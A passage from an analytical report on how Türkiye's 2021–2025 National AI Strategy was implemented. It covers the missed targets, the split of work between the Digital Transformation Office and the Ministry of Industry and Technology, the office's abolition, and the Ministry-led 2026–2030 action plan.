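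The officials gave no figure for AI's share of GDP either. When Jülide Sarıeroğlu, the commission's deputy chair, asked about the 5%, Civelek called it a very high share that Türkiye might reach "perhaps not in 2025" but without much delay. He thought the most important step was to close the gaps in computing infrastructure, which smaller firms in particular found hard to afford. He also called for better data and said the private sector would have to contribute, because productivity gains in government alone could not produce such a share. By Sarıeroğlu's recollection, TÜBİTAK had presented the same 5% to the commission a day earlier as a goal for the next ten years, not for 2025.

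A week after the hearing, Sarıgül, a member of the opposition Republican People's Party, sent a written question to Vice President Cevdet Yılmaz. He quoted the seven headline targets, noted that the Strategy was entering its last year and asked for the figures at the end of 2024, including AI's share of GDP, total and government employment in AI, and the country's rank. The DDO had just told parliament that it did not have the data needed to answer fully on jobs.

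### The first action plan and the 2024 update

The action plan that followed the Strategy covered 2021–2024. Yusuf Tancan, the DDO's acting head, told the commission that 60% of it had been completed. This is the office's own figure and measures activity more than results, because an institution can complete an action without making progress toward a target. Tancan did not break the figure down by priority, though Civelek singled out the Ministry of National Education's actions as very successful.

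It is also unclear what the 60% is a percentage of. A member asked whether the cancelled actions were part of the remaining 40%, and Tancan replied that some were and some were not. If the DDO left cancelled actions out of the total, the completion rate for the original plan was lower than 60%.

The government updated the plan in 2024, with a deadline at the end of 2025. According to TBMM's minutes, the new version had 71 new actions, with an emphasis on generative AI, skilled people and AI use by companies. Tancan said that ChatGPT did not exist when the first plan came out and that its arrival had changed how people saw the field. The DDO left out the completed actions, revised some of the others and dropped those that, in Civelek's words, had lost their meaning with current technology. He acknowledged that dropping them meant giving up partial progress on some.

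Civelek said that many of the Strategy's topics already looked "primitive" and that predicting AI four years ahead was nearly impossible. He expected the government to extend the Strategy by about a year and write a new one in 2026 or 2027.

### Poor targets or a changed world?

The officials say that events overtook a first strategy. Their explanation has real support, because the drafters warned of this in 2021 and the government revised its actions when the technology changed. Events could also explain part of the shortfall in academics. The drafters cited a figure from Stanford's AI Index that more than 60% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2018, but they gave no figure for Türkiye. The boom after ChatGPT probably made university jobs harder to fill.

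The drafters may instead have set the targets without a basis, which is the better explanation for most of the misses. The boom should have made it easier to reach 50,000 jobs or 5% of GDP, since both depend on demand for AI. The target for academics was doubtful even with the information available in 2021, because it required their number to quadruple in about four years in a country with one doctoral program in AI and five in related fields. The numbers also look more chosen than calculated, since the target is 1,000 for each of government jobs, theses, start-ups, open-source developers and open datasets. This is only weak evidence, because governments often round figures they have calculated properly.

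Events therefore explain the changes to the actions much better than they explain the targets, and they explain the missing employment figure least of all. The drafters knew in 2021 that they could not count AI workers and made occupational definitions one of their first measures. ChatGPT did not prevent officials from writing those definitions, yet more than three years later the government still could not say how many people worked in AI.

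## How the work was divided between the office and the ministry

The DDO and the Ministry wrote the Strategy together and shared responsibility for carrying it out. The text sets out each body's duties after publication fairly clearly, but it contains almost nothing about who drafted which parts.

### Who wrote which parts

In the official accounts, the office and the ministry drafted the strategy jointly. The 2021 program gave both bodies the same task, they ran the two workshops together, and Erdoğan thanks them in a single phrase in his foreword. According to the TBMM minutes of February 2025, Yusuf Tancan, the DDO's acting head, told the commission that they had prepared the document together. The drafters do not credit any chapter, priority or target to one body alone.

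Two details suggest that the DDO led the work. The Turkish Informatics Association knew by September 2020, probably before the formal assignment, of an AI strategy in preparation at the DDO. The DDO also put the finished document on its own website, according to the law firm Moroğlu Arseven's *Turkey's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy has been Published*. Both details are little evidence of who wrote the text, since the DDO could have started the project and hosted the result while others drafted half of it.

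The most likely division follows the two bodies' legal mandates, with the DDO drafting the parts on public data and AI in government, and the Ministry drafting those on research, start-ups and industry. The survey of firms in science parks would also have suited the Ministry, which oversees the parks. This is a guess based on what each body normally did. The priorities on regulation and international cooperation don't clearly belong to either body.

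### Two places to develop AI

The drafters planned two environments for developing AI and assigned one to each body. The DDO's Department of Big Data and AI Applications coordinates the Public AI Ecosystem, which follows and supports AI projects in central and local government. The Ministry's General Directorate of National Technology, through its Department of Digital Technologies, coordinates the Sectoral Co-Creation Laboratories. The laboratories belong to TÜBİTAK's AI institute and are open to the whole field, including companies and researchers. They had the higher project target for 2025, at least 100.

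The two environments overlap because public bodies can use both. A municipality that wanted to predict leaks in its water pipes, for example, could seek support through the Public AI Ecosystem or take its data to a laboratory. TÜBİTAK also worked on both sides. Tancan told the commission that the DDO coordinated the funding calls for the Public AI Ecosystem and ran them with TÜBİTAK's research funding directorate and its AI institute. The first call, in 2023, offered up to 10 million lira per project and drew 26 applications. The 2024 call raised the budget to 15 million.

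In practice, the DDO did more than coordinate, and it also worked outside government. Its specialists worked with doctors at Gazi University on a system that detects anomalies in brain scans. They also built a model that reads mammograms, and the Ministry of Health's cancer screening centres began using it in February 2024. Although the DDO's mandate dealt mainly with the state's use of its own data, another of its projects brought together 226 student AI clubs from 110 universities, with more than 60,000 members.

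### Two layers of governance

The drafters also designed a governance system with an upper layer for strategy and a lower layer for administrative and technical work, with the Steering Committee at the top. An AI Ecosystem Advisory Group of people from companies, universities and NGOs was to monitor progress and make suggestions to the committee. Action Plan Coordination Groups were to help the ministries that had to prepare and coordinate action plans. The DDO and the Ministry had seats in all these groups, and the coordinating ministry could invite outsiders.

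The lower layer has five working groups, on technical infrastructure, data governance, human resources, trustworthy AI, and law and ethics. It also covers the guides, data platforms and shared computing that institutions would need for their projects. In the shorter English edition, the Presidential Digital Transformation Office names three coordinators for this layer: its own AI department, the Ministry's Department of Digital Technologies and TÜBİTAK's AI institute. It doesn't say which of them leads each working group. Tancan reported that working groups of academics and of experts from public bodies and companies were supporting the implementation.

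Circular 2021/18 established the Steering Committee to develop national policy, spread the use of AI and monitor how institutions applied it. A summary of the circular by the law firm Moroğlu Arseven names two members, the head of the DDO and a deputy minister of industry and technology. Tancan described a larger body, with the Vice President, deputy ministers and heads of institutions. Both accounts can be correct if the firm named only the members from the two lead bodies. The DDO and the Ministry jointly ran the committee's secretariat, so neither controlled the agenda alone.

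The circular required the committee to meet at least once every three months, or at least 13 times between August 2021 and February 2025. By Tancan's count, it had met four times. He said that these meetings had shaped the main steps of implementation, but four is very few for a committee that was supposed to monitor 119 measures.

Vice President Cevdet Yılmaz announced a new AI committee after a meeting in Ankara on 31 October, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ministry establishes AI committee, VP says*. The committee belonged to the Turkish Standards Institute, which is under the Ministry, and its purpose was to follow and contribute to AI developments abroad.

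### Who was responsible for the 71 actions

The 2024–2025 action plan is the best evidence of how the work was divided, because it lists the institution or institutions responsible for each action. AGORA's *National AI Strategy 2024-2025 Action Plan (Turkey)* (2024) is an English translation. The table counts a shared action once for each responsible institution, so its totals add up to more than the plan's 71 actions.

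| Responsible institution | Alone | Shared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| TÜBİTAK | 11 | 7 | 18 |
| Ministry of Industry and Technology | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| DDO | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Ministry of National Education | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| Presidential Human Resources Office | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Turkish Employment Agency | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Council of Higher Education | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Fifteen other institutions have one or two actions each. One further action, on public projects that encourage wider use of AI, is assigned to "all relevant institutions", so in practice probably no particular institution is responsible for it.

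The DDO and the Ministry are jointly responsible for five actions, and one or both of them for 24. Neither is responsible for the other 47, about two thirds of the plan. The plan also lists "relevant" institutions, which are involved in an action but not responsible for it. Including these roles, the Ministry is named in 54 actions and the DDO in 38. The two bodies were therefore more coordinators than executors, and the Ministry had the wider reach. The Ministry's side was also stronger than its own 15 actions suggest, because the Ministry and its affiliate TÜBİTAK are together responsible for 30, about twice as many as the DDO. However, these counts don't reflect the size of the actions, which varies greatly. One action is to develop a large language model for Turkish, while another is to monitor international work on the free flow of data.

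The actions assigned to the DDO or the Ministry alone mostly follow the Strategy's division of work. The DDO is responsible for training public employees, keeping an inventory of government AI projects and writing a guide to managing them. The Ministry is responsible for a visa programme for foreign talent, an inventory of AI companies and the promotion of research clusters. The laboratories are an exception. The Ministry was supposed to coordinate them, but by 2024 TÜBİTAK was the responsible body, and the Ministry and the DDO were only "relevant". The wording was still "will be established" three years after the Strategy promised the laboratories, though it may refer to new ones.

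The five joint actions are mainly in fields that the two mandates had left open. They cover national rules in line with international norms, a committee to follow AI work abroad, two forms of international cooperation on language models, and national competitions for generative AI. In diplomacy, the two bodies had already divided the work by forum. The DDO negotiated the Council of Europe's AI convention on Türkiye's behalf, while the Ministry represented the country in the Friends Group of the Hiroshima Process, a G7 initiative on advanced AI. The Ministry, the DDO, the foreign ministry and the Directorate for EU Affairs are responsible for the committee on AI work abroad.

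Responsibility is most divided on trustworthy AI. At least six actions deal with rules, audits or certificates for safe and lawful AI, and five institutions are responsible for one or more of them. The DDO and the Turkish Standards Institute have a certification program for AI risk management, while the Institute and TÜBİTAK have a "Trusted Artificial Intelligence Seal". The two schemes may have different purposes, since the first concerns the risks of AI products and the second concerns audits and legal compliance, but a company with a new medical AI product could still reasonably be unsure which it needed.

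### The roadmap from a third body

A third presidential body, the Science, Technology and Innovation Policies Council, advises the President and issued its own AI Technology Roadmap in 2021, in the same month as the Strategy. The council started from a ranking of technology areas, and the roadmap then covers critical products and the research needed for them.

The DDO and the Ministry, by contrast, took their priorities from a comparison of policy documents and focused on conditions such as skills, data, law and cooperation between institutions. The two documents complement each other, at least in principle, because the roadmap covers which technologies to develop and the Strategy covers what the country needs in order to develop and use them.

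The two were only loosely connected. The drafters examined the council's decisions while preparing the Strategy, but the shorter edition doesn't name the council in either governance layer. The council also isn't listed as a responsible or relevant institution for any of the 71 actions. TÜBİTAK, with its research funding and its AI institute, was the obvious body to carry out the roadmap's projects, but the action plan doesn't link any TÜBİTAK action to the roadmap. The council has kept writing policy since then, and Kacır's foreword to the 2026–2030 plan lists the council's National AI Policy Document among the planners' sources.

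### The closure of the DDO

The DDO closed less than two months after its officials appeared before parliament. Presidential Decree No. 183 abolished it, according to the Turkish Court of Accounts (Sayıştay) in its audit report on the office for 2024. The report dates the decree's publication to 28 March 2024, which must be a misprint for 2025. The DDO was still at work in February 2025, and a Constitutional Court ruling (Anayasa Mahkemesi, 2025) dates the preceding decree, No. 182, to 26 March 2025. The Official Gazette's numbering also fits 2025, since the decree appeared in No. 32855, only 239 issues before the one of 1 December 2025.

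The Strategy therefore lost one of the two bodies that had drafted it, with nine months of its term left. The decree also removed the coordinator of the Public AI Ecosystem and half of the Steering Committee's secretariat. Another body may have taken over these duties at once, but a new permanent arrangement for AI came only on 24 December 2025, a week before the Strategy's term ended. The President signed two decrees that day, one for the office's former side of the work and one for the ministry's.

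The first, which concerns AI in government, created a General Directorate of Public Artificial Intelligence within the Cyber Security Directorate, a body under the Presidency, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President adopted Decree No. 192 amending the Presidential Decree*. The Cyber Security Directorate also received digital government functions. Tancan had described the DDO's four fields as AI, e-government, cyber security and the digital transformation of the public sector, so most of the DDO's old portfolio is now back in one body. The emphasis may change, however, because a security agency is likely to be more cautious about sharing public data than a digital transformation office.

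The other decree strengthened the Ministry. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Decree No. 191 amending Certain Presidential Decrees* reports that the General Directorate of National Technology became the General Directorate of National Technology and Artificial Intelligence and gained new duties, including developing a national data centre and cloud computing infrastructure. The division between the state and the economy thus survived the DDO's closure, but the two sides were no longer equal partners in national strategy.

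### The Ministry takes the lead

The action plan for 2026–2030 was published under the Ministry's name alone. Polat (2026), in *Presidential Circular on Türkiye’s Artificial Intelligence Action Plan (2026–2030)*, reports that the Ministry coordinated its preparation with public bodies, companies, universities and civil society. Circular 2026/9, published on 18 August 2026, sets out how institutions are to implement it.

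The governance system has changed at every level where the DDO and the Ministry used to share the work.

| | Strategy (2021) | Action plan (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared by | The DDO and the Ministry | The Ministry, in cooperation with others |
| Highest body | Steering Committee, chaired by the Vice President | National AI Board, chaired by the President |
| Secretariat | The DDO and the Ministry | The Ministry |
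| Coordination of AI in government | The DDO | Public AI directorate, within a Program Office at the Ministry |

According to *Türkiye Yapay Zekâ Eylem Planı*, the Board will approve yearly implementation plans, direct large public investments and settle disputes over authority between institutions. The Program Office will prepare the yearly plans and run a public website showing each action's responsible institution, budget and status. The public AI directorate takes part in this office to plan and coordinate AI in government, so it still covers the DDO's subject but without the equal standing the DDO had.

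The planners also want every action to have a matrix showing which institution does the work, which is accountable for it, and which must be consulted or informed. They expect this to reduce overlapping powers, duplicated work and tasks without a clear owner. This suggests that the earlier arrangement had such problems, but the evidence is weak, because such matrices are a standard management tool and the planners don't mention the DDO or any particular failure.

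### Was shared leadership a mistake?

The case for two leaders was strong in 2021. The DDO had the mandate for government data and was part of the Presidency, which probably made it easier to get ministries to cooperate. The Ministry had the mandate for industry, along with TÜBİTAK's researchers and funding. Either one alone would have had to write about a field in which the other had the authority and the contacts. The arrangement also helped when the DDO closed, because the Ministry had worked on the Strategy from the beginning and could go on to prepare the next plan.

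Dividing the work meant that outsiders could get different answers about the same policy, as the parliamentary commission apparently did when TÜBİTAK and the DDO gave it different dates for the 5% GDP target. The two certification schemes also suggest that nobody had final authority.

The DDO and the Ministry had little control over the other institutions, which was a more serious weakness than the blurred responsibility between the two of them. In the 2024–2025 plan, 56 of the 71 actions have a single responsible institution, but the two leaders couldn't make sure that institution did the work. The missing definitions of AI occupations are an example. The Turkish original, *Ulusal Yapay Zekâ Stratejisi 2024-2025 Eylem Planı*, lists the task of preparing national occupational standards for AI twice in almost identical words, under Priority 1 and Priority 6. Both times the Vocational Qualifications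 Authority is solely responsible. The DDO isn't even among the relevant institutions for the first entry, yet its officials had to explain to parliament why nobody could count the country's AI workers.

The Steering Committee was responsible for pressing institutions other than the Office and the Ministry to finish their work, but it rarely met. Putting the Ministry in sole charge would not have solved this, because it can't give orders to the Ministry of National Education or the Council of Higher Education. A board chaired by the President can give them orders, but it would need to meet more often than the committee did.
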